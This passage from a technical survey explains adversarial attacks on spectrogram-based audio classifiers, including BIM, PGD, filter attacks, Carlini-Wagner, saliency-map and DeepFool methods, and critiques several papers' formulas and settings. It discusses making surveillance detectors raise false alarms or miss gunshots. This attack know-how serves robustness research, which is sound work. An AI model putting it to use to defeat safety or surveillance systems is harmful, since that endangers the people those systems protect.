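The product αK must be at least ε for any cell to reach the limit. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* uses α = 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, or 10 iterations for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This rule is a heuristic, chosen to let cells reach the limit without the experiments requiring too much computation.

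An attacker also has to decide when to stop. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) describe either ending the loop at the first misclassification or continuing to push the input further beyond the boundary. Esmaeilpour and colleagues call the first method BIM-a and the second, with a fixed number of iterations, BIM-b. In a targeted attack, BIM-a must continue until the classifier outputs t, because a program that stops at any misclassification will often stop at a class other than t.

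BIM-b usually gives the chosen class a higher probability than BIM-a does, but BIM-a usually produces a smaller perturbation. BIM-a's perturbation is still not the smallest possible one, which minimum-size attacks search for directly.

With the same settings, BIM-a should fool the classifier on at least as many recordings as BIM-b. BIM-a stops as soon as a recording is misclassified, and any recording that BIM-b leaves misclassified must have crossed the decision boundary at some iteration. Yet BIM-b scored higher than BIM-a in 22 of Esmaeilpour and colleagues' 27 comparisons on MFCC, STFT and wavelet classifiers. The settings may have differed. Many BIM-a spectrograms may also have been so close to the boundary that rounding them to whole grey levels undid the attack, or the "AUC score" may reward confident errors.

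The printed formulas add to the doubt. Esmaeilpour and colleagues use one symbol, δ, for both α and ε, as Feinman and colleagues do with ε. With α = ε, the first iteration is FGSM, and from then on each cell can take only its original value or either end of its allowed interval, so any later gain comes from switching between these three values. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also write the gradient at xₙ rather than x′ₙ. This is most likely a slip, since Mądry and colleagues drop the iteration index in the same place. If xₙ did mean the original spectrogram, every iteration would repeat the same step and BIM would never improve on FGSM.

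Sallo and colleagues treat the step size and perturbation limit as separate settings, but report a step of 1 with a limit ε that starts at 0.0015. At that limit, every iteration overshoots and clipping returns each cell to one end of its allowed interval, so BIM loses the small steps that distinguish it from FGSM. The original step of 1 was for values from 0 to 255, whereas a limit of 0.0015 makes sense only on a much smaller scale. They say they measured ε in the L2 norm, but clipping to [−ε, ε] imposes an L∞ limit. If every cell changed by 0.0015, the perturbation's L2 norm would be about 1.65.

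### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes the same loop. After each step, it replaces any input outside the allowed set with the closest input inside it, an operation called projection. Under an L∞ limit, projection is the same as clipping. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) applies a targeted version of PGD to images.

1. Start from x plus uniform random noise between −ε and ε in every cell.
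2. Compute the gradient of J towards t at the current input.
3. Move every cell by α against the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back to within ε of the original and into the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for K iterations.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general rule of taking a step of length α in the steepest direction for the norm in use, then projecting onto the ball of radius ε. For an L2 limit, the targeted step is −αg/‖g‖₂. If the total perturbation δ is then longer than ε, the program multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Clipping to the valid range afterwards can't break the limit, because the original spectrogram is valid and clipping only moves cells closer to it.

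BIM is PGD with an L∞ limit and no random start, and the software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements it that way. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) calls BIM "iter_FGSM". *Torchattacks* (2020), another library, takes the limit, step size, number of steps and random start as separate arguments, so an experiment that reports all four is easy to repeat.

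Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient because it made the step size simpler to choose. Raw gradients vary greatly in size between inputs, while a sign step always moves a cell by α. But in *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that iterative sign attacks run without restarts are still highly sensitive to step size. They got better results on two image datasets by drawing the step size at random, without extra computation.

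The random start lets the attacker run the attack several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, although the perturbations themselves were far apart. They took the similar losses as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Restarts still helped somewhat against a handwritten-digit classifier they had trained to resist attacks, lowering its accuracy from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20, at 40 iterations per start.

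A random start makes it harder to keep the perturbation quiet. Uniform noise of up to 8 grey levels has a root-mean-square size of 4.6 levels before the first gradient step. If the attack succeeds after two or three small steps, most of the perturbation is random noise that does not help produce the target class.

### Three iterations on four cells

A four-cell patch of an 8-bit spectrogram is enough to show how the settings interact. The perturbation limit is ε = 8, the step size is α = 3, and valid values run from 0 to 255. The gradients of the loss for the target class are made up for this example. Each step lowers the cells with positive gradients and raises those with negative ones.

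| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 60 | 5 | 200 |
| Allowed values | 112–128 | 52–68 | 0–13 | 192–208 |
| Gradient 1 | −0.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| After iteration 1 | 123 | 57 | 2 | 203 |
| Gradient 2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| After iteration 2 | 126 | 54 | −1 → 0 | 200 |
| Gradient 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| After iteration 3 | 129 → 128 | 57 | −3 → 0 | 203 |
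| Total change | +8 | −3 | −5 | +3 |

The gradient in the top-left cell keeps the same sign throughout. The third step would raise the cell to 129, nine levels above its original value, so clipping returns it to 128, and further iterations could not raise it higher. The bottom-left cell changes by only 5 because it reaches 0, the lowest valid value, before it reaches the perturbation limit. In the two right-hand cells, the gradient changes sign and the attack reverses an earlier step.

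FGSM with the same limit would have used only the first row of gradients and changed the cells by +8, −8, −5 and +8. Its perturbation would have had an L2 size of 14.7, compared with 10.3 after three iterations of BIM. If the limit were an L2 size of 8, projection would scale the final BIM perturbation by 8/10.3, to about +6.2, −2.3, −3.9 and +2.3.

### When one step fails

A single gradient step works well when the gradient at the original spectrogram still gives a good attack direction at the perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. With larger limits, the gradient changes between the original spectrogram and the limit, and FGSM can fail whatever ε the attacker picks.

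A made-up two-class case shows how. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to two cells, and let the chosen class lead the true class by

$$m=-2+(2d_1-d_1^2)+\tfrac{1}{4}d_2$$

The attack succeeds when m is positive. The first cell's contribution to m peaks at d₁ = 1 and is negative beyond 2, while the second cell's contribution grows slowly but steadily as that cell is raised. Both gradients are positive at the start, so FGSM raises both cells by the same ε. This gives m = −2 + 2.25ε − ε², which never rises above −0.73. No single step length works, because the attack requires a small change to the first cell and a large change to the second.

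BIM with α = 1 and ε = 8 reaches d₁ = d₂ = 1 after the first iteration. The gradient for the first cell is then zero, so that cell does not change further while the second keeps rising. After five iterations, the lead is 0.25, the chosen class has a probability of 56%, and BIM-a stops. BIM-b continues until the second cell reaches its limit at 8, where the lead is 1 and the probability is 73%.

Having many classes is another reason to recompute the gradient. As the true class's score falls, a wrong class other than the target may become the top prediction, and only a new gradient will strongly reduce that class's score. This matters much more for a targeted attack, since an untargeted one has already succeeded once any wrong class is the top prediction.

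The image experiments fit this account. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, FGSM halved the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier even at the smallest limits tested, but raising ε to 32 grey levels lowered it almost no further. Accuracy approached zero only as ε rose to 128, where people could not recognise the images either. BIM produced better adversarial images than FGSM for limits below 48. Its targeted form, aimed at the least likely class, caused most images to be misclassified at fairly small limits. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that this attack caused more than 99% of images to be misclassified, though not necessarily as the chosen class.

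The methods differ more clearly on networks trained to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on small photographs against PGD with ε = 8. Under attacks with the same limit, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with 7 iterations of PGD and 45.8% with 20. Without such training, one step can be enough to cause many errors. FGSM reduced the accuracy of their ordinary digit network from 99.2% to 6.4%, though with a generous limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

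In tests on environmental sounds, FGSM scored higher than BIM-b in 18 of Esmaeilpour and colleagues' 27 comparisons, even though BIM-b used many more gradients. This should be rare when both attacks have the same perturbation limit. The most likely explanation is that ε had no upper limit, which would let FGSM succeed by destroying the spectrogram, as it did with images at ε = 128. Esmaeilpour and colleagues average their scores over different budgets, so their tables don't show whether this happened. The high FGSM scores are therefore weak evidence that one small step is enough to fool a spectrogram classifier.

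### Limiting a filter instead of each cell

All the limits so far let each cell change independently, which would not happen with a microphone or room. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker to a filter. For each mel band i, the attacker chooses one gain hᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which applies to the whole recording. On a mel spectrogram of 64 bands and 431 frames, the attacker therefore chooses 64 numbers instead of 27,584.

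When applied to magnitudes, ε = 0.1 lets each band rise by 0.8 dB or fall by 0.9 dB, and ε = 0.5 lets it rise by 3.5 dB or fall by 6 dB. At ε = 1, a band can double in magnitude or disappear. The 8-level limit on an 80 dB picture similarly restricts each cell's gain to between 0.75 and 1.34. The filter attack also requires all cells in a band to share one gain.

The attack is a modified PGD. It begins with all gains at 1, not at a random point, and updates them by

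$$h_i\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(h_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\sum_{j}\big(\nabla_{x'}J(x',y)\big)_{i,j}\Big),\qquad x'=h\cdot x$$

where j runs over the time frames. It stops at the first misclassification or after a preset number of steps. This is an untargeted attack, and Dettmer and colleagues did not test a targeted version.

The formula appears to omit the cell's original value. By the chain rule, the gradient for a gain is the sum over frames of each cell's gradient multiplied by its original value, because a gain changes a loud cell more than a quiet one. Suppose a band has two frames with magnitudes 10 and 0.1 and gradients +0.1 and −0.5. The printed formula gives −0.4 and lowers the gain, but the correct sum is +0.95 and raises it. If the code follows the formula, some steps change the gain in the wrong direction, and a corrected attack would probably be more effective.

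Dettmer and colleagues attacked two pretrained networks: CNN14, with 64 bands, and the spectrogram transformer PaSST, with 128. They fine-tuned five copies of each on ESC-50, on 35 spoken command words and on about 306,000 musical instrument notes. Accuracy fell markedly on all three datasets, even for small ε. The filter attack beat a random search within the same limits for every combination of network and dataset except CNN14 on the instrument notes, where the difference was not statistically significant. Dettmer and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves and give neither the step size nor the number of steps, so readers can't precisely compare the attack's strength with that of a cell-by-cell attack.

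At ε = 1, setting every gain to zero would erase the recording and reduce any classifier to guessing. Neither the filter attack nor the random search reliably found this solution. PGD starts from the unfiltered recording and follows the local gradient, which may not lead towards silence, so a successful perturbation may exist within the limit even when the attack fails.

Dettmer and colleagues also trained PaSST on filtered examples, with a separate model for each limit from 0.1 to 1.0. Training with even small limits made the models more robust on all three datasets but slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings. On the two larger datasets, training took up to ten times as long. ESC-50 remained the easiest to attack, which they suggest may be due to its small training set of 1,200 recordings.

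They argue that filtered recordings sound more natural than those from ordinary attacks because the filter leaves rhythm and timing intact. They provide listening examples but ran no listening test. They propose one as future work, along with a perturbation limit stated as an SNR. For a filter, SNR would be a poor measure of what people notice. For example, doubling every gain adds a perturbation as strong as the recording (an SNR of 0 dB), but the listener hears the same recording 6 dB louder.

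## Line searches and attacks that look for the smallest change

The attacks in the previous section start from a perturbation limit and try to force a wrong label within it. An attacker can also insist on the target class and make the perturbation as small as possible. For a spectrogram x of n cells with values between 0 and 1, a target class t and a classifier that gives the label C, the problem is

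$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

For each recording, these attacks give the size of the smallest successful perturbation they find, which is more informative than success or failure at one limit. If the sizes for four recordings are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, an attacker with a limit of 0.6 succeeds on two of them and an attacker with a limit of 1.0 succeeds on three. Each size is only an upper bound on the minimum, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

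Gradient methods can't handle the condition C(x+δ) = t directly. The label stays the same across a region and then jumps, so it has no useful slope. Attacks usually replace the condition with a loss and minimize the sum of that loss and the size of the perturbation, with a constant c setting their relative weight.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues used cross-entropy as the loss and solved

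$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2+J(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

For each value of c, they ran the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). It uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, so it chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. The box-constrained version keeps every cell within the valid range. When the optimiser finishes, the attacker checks the label, changes c and runs the optimiser again.

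In this objective, c multiplies the size of the perturbation. If c is very large, the optimiser leaves the recording unchanged, and if c is near zero, it reaches the target with a larger change than necessary. The smallest successful perturbation should therefore lie at the largest c that still works. Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the minimum c, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes raising c until the attack succeeds. Both descriptions are backwards for the formula as printed, though they would be right if c multiplied the loss. Carlini and Wagner describe the same attack without this problem, as solving the objective for many values of c, using bisection or any other one-dimensional method, to find the closest adversarial example.

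This penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation. Szegedy and colleagues still used it to find a very close adversarial example for every sample they tried. In one set of 64 photographs, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel value (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the optimisation required too much computation at the time to repeat inside a training loop.

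Esmaeilpour and colleagues present L-BFGS as the baseline for attacks on spectrograms, but their comparison tables cover six other attacks. They explain c in the Carlini-Wagner attack by referring to the L-BFGS formula, although raising c has opposite effects in the two attacks.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner made three changes. They used the logit margin f described earlier instead of cross-entropy, they moved c to the loss, and they rewrote the input so that it could never leave the valid range. In full, the L2 attack solves

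$$\min_{w}\ \left\|\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)-x\right\|_2^2+c\cdot f\!\left(\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)\right)$$

The altered spectrogram is x′ = ½(tanh w + 1), computed cell by cell. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes, and the optimiser can change w freely. The procedure has an inner loop and an outer one:

1. Rescale the spectrogram to values from 0 to 1 and convert each cell to w = arctanh(2x − 1).
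2. Pick a starting value for c.
3. Run gradient descent on w with this c, and remember the smallest perturbation so far that reached the target.
4. Lower c if the run succeeded, or raise it if the run failed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times and return the smallest successful perturbation from all the runs.

To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner tested 20 values of c per image with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 gradients per image. They used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step length for each variable separately. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave equally good results but took longer. Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, so most of the 10,000 iterations were a precaution. An implementation can therefore save much of this computation by early stopping, which ends the inner loop once the objective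 stops falling. Stopping at the first success would skip the later iterations that shrink the perturbation.

The change of variables makes silent cells, which are black in the spectrogram picture, slow to change. The slope of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey cell, about 0.02 for a cell at 0.01, and zero for a black one. A black cell would also need w = −∞. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* therefore shrinks the values slightly before the conversion, which puts black cells at about w = −7.25. If Adam moved w by 0.01 per iteration, a black cell would need about 450 iterations to rise by one grey level, and a picture may contain thousands of such cells.

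This may matter little in practice. Images of handwritten digits are also mostly black, and Carlini and Wagner compared the change of variables with two alternatives on them. With random targets, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 when they clipped the image after each step, and 4.11 when they put the clipping inside the objective.

The spectrogram papers misprint this part of the attack. Esmaeilpour and colleagues give x′ = ½[tanh(arctanh(x) + δ) + 1]. With δ = 0 this equals ½(x + 1), so an unperturbed cell of 0.2 becomes 0.6. The formula makes sense only for a spectrogram rescaled to run from −1 to 1, but then the distance term compares values on two scales. Sallo and colleagues write arctan instead of arctanh and leave out a bracket, so their loss applies to values between 0.5 and 1.5. They ran their attacks with Foolbox, an established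 software library, so these errors probably did not affect their results.

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding to whole grey levels. When rounding made an attack fail, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, which always worked.

*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) applies the untargeted form of the attack, with λ in place of c, to networks with a layer based on tropical geometry. It also proposes a version adapted to that layer.

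### Why c has to be searched for

A one-cell example makes the role of c visible. Suppose the classifier reports the target once the cell has risen by 0.4, and the loss is the distance still missing. The attack then minimises

$$\delta^2+c\cdot\max(0.4-\delta,\;0)$$

Below δ = 0.4, the slope is 2δ − c, which is zero at δ = c/2. If c is less than 0.8, this point is short of the boundary and the optimiser stops there, because another small step towards the target would increase δ² by more than it reduces the loss. If c is 0.8 or more, the slope is negative all the way to 0.4. Beyond 0.4, the only remaining term is δ², which increases with δ, so the minimum is exactly at the boundary.

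An attacker who doesn't know the number 0.8 can find it by bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half where the attack goes from failing to succeeding. Starting from the interval 0 to 1, the search goes as follows.

| Test | c | Minimum at | Boundary reached? | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | δ = 0.25 | no | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | δ = 0.375 | no | 0.75 to 1 |
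| 3 | 0.875 | δ = 0.4 | yes | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | δ = 0.4 | yes | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

Setting c to 1,000 and skipping the search can produce a larger perturbation than necessary. Every c above 0.8 has the same minimum, but gradient descent can overshoot it when c is large. With a step size of 0.1 and c = 0.8125, the first step moves the cell by 0.08, and after 19 steps the cell has just crossed the boundary, with a total change of 0.4004. With c = 10, the first step moves it by 1.0, and an attack that stopped there would return a perturbation two and a half times as large as necessary.

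If the optimiser continues, the distance term pulls the cell back to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so the damage is small as long as the program saves its best result. The optimiser retraces its path when there is only one cell, but it may not when there are thousands. Carlini and Wagner explain that a large c makes the first steps greedy, so they follow whichever direction reduces the loss most easily, regardless of distance, and the optimiser can end up at a distant part of the boundary. They also suggest starting from several random points near the original to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum.

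In tests on handwritten digits with values of c from 0.01 to 100, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger perturbations. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best perturbation found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

These values don't carry over to other classifiers. In the one-cell example, a boundary at distance b requires c ≥ 2b/s, where s is how fast the loss falls as the cell rises. A network with logits 100 times as large needs a c only a hundredth as large. If the cells run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the squared distance is 65,025 times as large, and c has to grow by the same factor to give the same result.

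The attacker therefore often has no upper bound for the bisection. The toolbox doubles c until an attack succeeds and only then narrows the interval. In the one-cell example, doubling from 0.01 fails seven times and succeeds at 1.28. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions a much faster option, fixing c for the whole experiment. Recordings that need a larger c then count as failures, and those that could use a smaller one may get larger perturbations than necessary.

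The loss also has to work with a constant c throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner tried a loss that depends directly on the target's probability, max(0.5 − p_t, 0). At the original image this probability is almost zero and nearly flat, so the optimiser makes progress only with a huge c, about a million on average. Near the boundary the slope is far steeper, and the same c is much too large. The logit margin avoids this problem because the target's logit changes almost linearly between the original image and the boundary.

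They blame the same imbalance for the poor results of cross-entropy, but this explanation is less convincing. By the gradient formula given earlier, the gradient of cross-entropy towards the target is largest when the target's probability is near zero, so the attack doesn't need a huge c to get started.

### Four searches with one name

Papers call the search for c a line search because it varies a single number. They also use the term for other one-dimensional searches, and some attacks contain two line searches.

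| Number varied | Where it occurs | Cost of one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off constant c | L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner attacks | A complete optimisation of the perturbation |
| Step length in a chosen direction | Inside L-BFGS and some versions of gradient descent | One evaluation of the objective, sometimes with a gradient |
| Size ε of a single FGSM step | Search for the smallest step that works | One classification |
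| Spread σ of random probes | Gradient estimates in black-box attacks | A batch of classifications, or a whole attack |

In numerical optimisation, "line search" normally refers to choosing the step length. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) classes L-BFGS as a line search method in this sense, because it repeatedly picks a direction and moves along it. In the one-cell example, with c fixed at 0.875 throughout, the objective starts at 0.35 and the direction is upwards. A step of 1 raises the objective to 1.0, while steps of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give 0.25, 0.194 and 0.256. The search settles on the step of 0.25, and the optimiser computes a new gradient from there.

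The toolbox's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack does both. Its inner loop doubles or halves the step length at each iteration instead of using Adam, and its outer loop changes c. In a reported experiment, "ten line search steps" for such an attack could mean ten complete optimisations or ten trial step lengths in one iteration.

For FGSM, the gradient sign gives the direction, so only ε has to be chosen. The toolbox starts with a small ε and increases it by that same amount each time until the label changes or ε exceeds a maximum.

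The search for σ belongs to attacks without access to the weights. A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient by adding random noise to the input and watching how the target's probability reacts:

$$g\approx\frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_t(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

Each uᵢ is an array of standard random noise and m is the number of queries. If σ is very small, rounding errors can hide the differences in probability, while a large σ makes the estimate average over a region where the slope varies. In the one black-box attack they ran, Sallo and colleagues tuned the variance of this estimate, σ², with what they call an iterative line search. A white-box attacker computes the gradient directly, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

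The same paper is ambiguous about the Carlini-Wagner attack. Sallo and colleagues list "the search step c ∈ {1,3,5,7}" with 25, 100, 1,000 or 1,500 iterations "associated with every c", which literally means that the attack used four fixed values of c. But they also say that a binary search determines c, and a binary search would not use a fixed list of values. A 2022 paper by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2020 paper, describes a similar setting as {1, 3, 7, 9} "for search steps in c", with a number of iterations "in each search step". The 2020 list therefore probably gives the number of search steps.

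The two readings describe quite different attacks. If the numbers are values of c, their effect depends on the scale of the spectrogram and the logits, and the paper gives neither. If they are numbers of steps, an attack with one step uses only the starting value of c, so it doesn't search. Seven steps would narrow an interval from 0 to 1 to a width of less than 0.01, but a search that starts at 0.01 and has to keep doubling c would reach only 0.64, and in the one-cell example it would fail at every step.

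### The saliency map attack

The Jacobian saliency map attack minimises the number of changed cells, the L0 size, regardless of how much each cell changes. It works greedily, repeatedly picking two cells and altering them. The attack is named after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every cell.

For a pair of cells p and q, let α be the sum of the two derivatives of the target's score, and β the sum of the derivatives of all other scores. Raising both cells helps if α is positive and β is negative. Among all such pairs, the attack chooses the one with the largest |αβ| and raises both cells by a fixed amount θ. It stops when the classifier outputs the target, when it has changed the permitted share of cells, or when no suitable pair is left.

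Pairs work better than single cells because one cell can offset the other's unwanted effect on the logits. Suppose raising the first cell adds 3 to the target's logit and 1 to the sum of the other logits, while raising the second adds 1 to the target's logit and subtracts 2 from that sum. The first cell doesn't qualify alone because it raises the sum of the other logits. Together, the two cells have α = 4 and β = −1, which gives a score of 4, while the second cell alone scores 2.

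Searching all pairs takes a lot of computation, since the 110,767-cell STFT array described earlier has about 6 billion of them. Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet for this reason and recorded it as failing on every image. The search is unnecessary if the attack uses probabilities instead of logits. Probabilities sum to one, so β is always −α, and the best pair is the two cells with the largest derivatives. The toolbox uses this shortcut. The ImageNet failure is therefore a limit of the implementation Carlini and Wagner used, at least for the version with probabilities.

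Carlini and Wagner point out another weakness of the logit version, in that it treats all classes as equally important. It rejects a change that adds 10 to the target's logit and 15 to the least likely class's logit, even if that class has no chance of being predicted.

The saliency map attack doesn't find the smallest number of cells to change, although that is its aim. Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack that works in the opposite direction, first allowing every pixel to change and then excluding those that contribute least. On handwritten digits with random targets, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for the two versions of the saliency map attack.

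A perturbation that changes only a few cells can still be loud. On a spectrogram spanning 80 dB, raising one black cell to white adds 80 dB at that moment and frequency, which a listener might hear as a brief chirp if someone converted the array back into sound. With a positive θ, the attack can only add energy. The toolbox also accepts a negative θ, which reverses both conditions so that the attack can only remove energy.

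Esmaeilpour and colleagues print the score for raising cells, α|β|, whereas Sallo and colleagues print |α|β, which is positive only where lowering the cell would help the attack. Neither group reports whether its attack raised or lowered the cells.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues' iteration setting is also hard to follow. They set the number of iterations to the number of pixels times the maximum distortion, divided by a scaling factor that ranges from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. A factor of 0 is impossible because it means dividing by zero. For a 128 by 128 pixel picture and a distortion of 1.5/255, which they give as the ideal maximum, a factor of 40 allows two iterations. Yet their tables report about 90 gradients or more for this attack, so the formula can't describe what they ran unless the distortion was far larger.

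### DeepFool

DeepFool has no constant to tune. It pretends that the network is linear, computes the shortest path to the nearest class boundary, goes there, and repeats the calculation from the new position. For the original class y, each step first finds the class l whose boundary appears closest,

$$l=\arg\min_{k\ne y}\frac{|z_k-z_y|}{\|\nabla z_k-\nabla z_y\|_2}$$

and then moves straight towards it:

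$$x'\leftarrow x'+\frac{|z_l-z_y|}{\|\nabla z_l-\nabla z_y\|_2^2}\,\big(\nabla z_l-\nabla z_y\big)$$

In a linear classifier, the fraction in the first formula is the distance to a boundary, so one step of length 0.5 in the earlier linear example ends exactly on the boundary with class B.

For a curved boundary, suppose the true class leads by 3 − 4δ + δ², which falls to zero at δ = 1. At the start the lead is 3 and the slope is −4, so the first step goes to δ = 0.75. There the lead is 0.56 and the slope is −2.5, so the second step goes to 0.975. The third reaches 0.9997. Each step lands short of the boundary, so the attack finally multiplies the whole perturbation by slightly more than one. An overshoot of 2% gives 1.0197, which changes the label.

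DeepFool is fast, but it does not find the smallest possible perturbations. Its average L2 perturbation was larger than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack by a factor of about 1.6 on handwritten digits, 5 on CIFAR-10 and almost 3 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack targeted the easiest class on the first two datasets and was untargeted on ImageNet.

The attack is untargeted because the classifier's geometry, rather than the attacker, determines l. A targeted version would set l = t at every step, measure the gap between t and the current highest-scoring class, and continue until t scores highest.

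### False alarms and hidden gunshots

*Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems* (Ntalampiras, 2022) tests four targeted attacks on a classifier that detects danger in city noise. The classifier is a convolutional network that takes log-mel spectrograms with 40 bands and labels each recording as ordinary background (traffic, rain, wind, crowds), a gunshot or a car crash. The recordings came from professional sound-effects collections and totalled almost four hours, 70% of it background. The network labelled 99.1% of them correctly.

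He used the toolbox's versions of FGSM, projected gradient descent, the saliency map attack and the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack. He counted an attack as successful only if the classifier reported the chosen class, so his figures are targeted success rates, which the Montreal papers do not provide. In one scenario, the attacker raises a false alarm by making background noise look like a gunshot or crash, and in the other, the attacker disguises a gunshot or crash as background noise.

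The saliency map attack caused false alarms almost every time at the lowest strength, ε = 0.1, and every time at 0.5, with relatively small perturbations. FGSM and projected gradient descent did worse, the Carlini-Wagner attack did worst, and none of the three improved much as ε rose.

Attempts to hide a dangerous sound mostly failed. The highest success rate was about 15%, which FGSM reached at ε = 1. The saliency map attack did much worse than it had at causing false alarms. Ntalampiras shows a gunshot and a car crash that the attack failed to disguise even at ε = 0.5, the strength at which every attempt to cause a false alarm had succeeded.

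He suggests that abrupt, clipping sounds are inherently hard to smooth away. Another explanation is that the attack may only add energy. He observes that the saliency map attack tends to add new elements to the spectrogram, mostly at low frequencies, instead of distorting existing ones, which is what a positive θ would produce. An attack that can only add energy can make rain resemble a gunshot but can't remove the bang from a gunshot recording. He doesn't say what ε stands for in this attack. If it is θ, all the values he tried were positive, and a run with negative values would have been a fairer test of whether the attack can hide a gunshot.

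That can't be the whole explanation, since the other attacks can lower cells as well as raise them. Their settings may have been too weak. Projected gradient descent should normally do at least as well as FGSM under the same limit, yet FGSM did better in the hiding scenario. Ntalampiras gives neither the step size nor the number of iterations, and too few iterations could produce this result.

The Carlini-Wagner figures need similar caution. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack penalises every cell whose change exceeds a threshold, lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it, and stops when it can't go lower. It reached every target in their image tests. The toolbox replaces this with a simpler method that keeps each cell within ε of its original value and only minimises the margin loss, so it doesn't look for the smallest change. The low success rates in Milan are therefore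 weak evidence about the original attack. The 15% is better read as the result of these runs than as a measure of how safe gunshot detection is.

Ntalampiras describes the attacks as requiring no knowledge of the classifier, but all four use its gradients, so the experiment is white-box. The attacks alter spectrograms, and the paper doesn't describe turning any altered spectrogram back into sound. It announces a listening experiment but gives no results.

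He also compared the classifier's confidence before and after the attacks. In the false-alarm scenario, confidence was lower for altered recordings, and he proposes using this as a warning sign. The saliency map attack stops as soon as the label changes, so low confidence is expected, and an attacker could avoid the warning by continuing for a few more steps. In the hiding scenario, confidence after the few successful attacks was about as high as for untouched recordings.

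## Turning an altered spectrogram back into sound

To fool a system that accepts only sound, the attacker needs a waveform whose spectrogram contains the perturbation. Such a waveform is hard to find because the spectrogram omits phase and its frames overlap, and often none exists.

### Two overlapping frames

A recording of three samples, 3, 1 and 2, can be split into two-sample frames that overlap by half. The first frame holds 3 and 1, and the second holds 1 and 2. Without a window to fade the edges, the Fourier transform of each frame consists of the sum and difference of its samples, which are 4 and 2 for the first frame and 3 and −1 for the second. The spectrogram keeps only the magnitudes, so −1 becomes 1 and the phase, which for two-sample frames is just a plus or minus sign, is lost.

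The magnitudes 4 and 2 fit the samples 3 and 1, but they also fit 1 and 3, and either pair with both signs reversed. The overlap between frames removes most of this ambiguity. The second frame's magnitudes fit only samples of sizes 2 and 1, in either order, and the middle sample belongs to both frames, so its size must be 1. Only the sign of the whole recording remains undetermined.

The attacker raises the second frame's sum from 3 to 3.5 and leaves the other three cells alone. The second frame now requires samples of size 2.25 and 1.25, while the first still requires 3 and 1. No middle sample fits both frames, so no recording has this spectrogram.

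The attacker can still make a sound from the altered spectrogram. With the original signs, the second frame becomes 1.25 and 2.25. The inverse STFT averages the two values for the middle sample, 1 and 1.25, and returns the recording 3, 1.125, 2.25. A classifier that analyses this recording gets the values in the last row.

| | Frame 1, sum | Frame 1, difference | Frame 2, sum | Frame 2, difference |
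|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Attacker's array | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| After rebuilding the sound | 4.125 | 1.875 | 3.375 | 1.125 |

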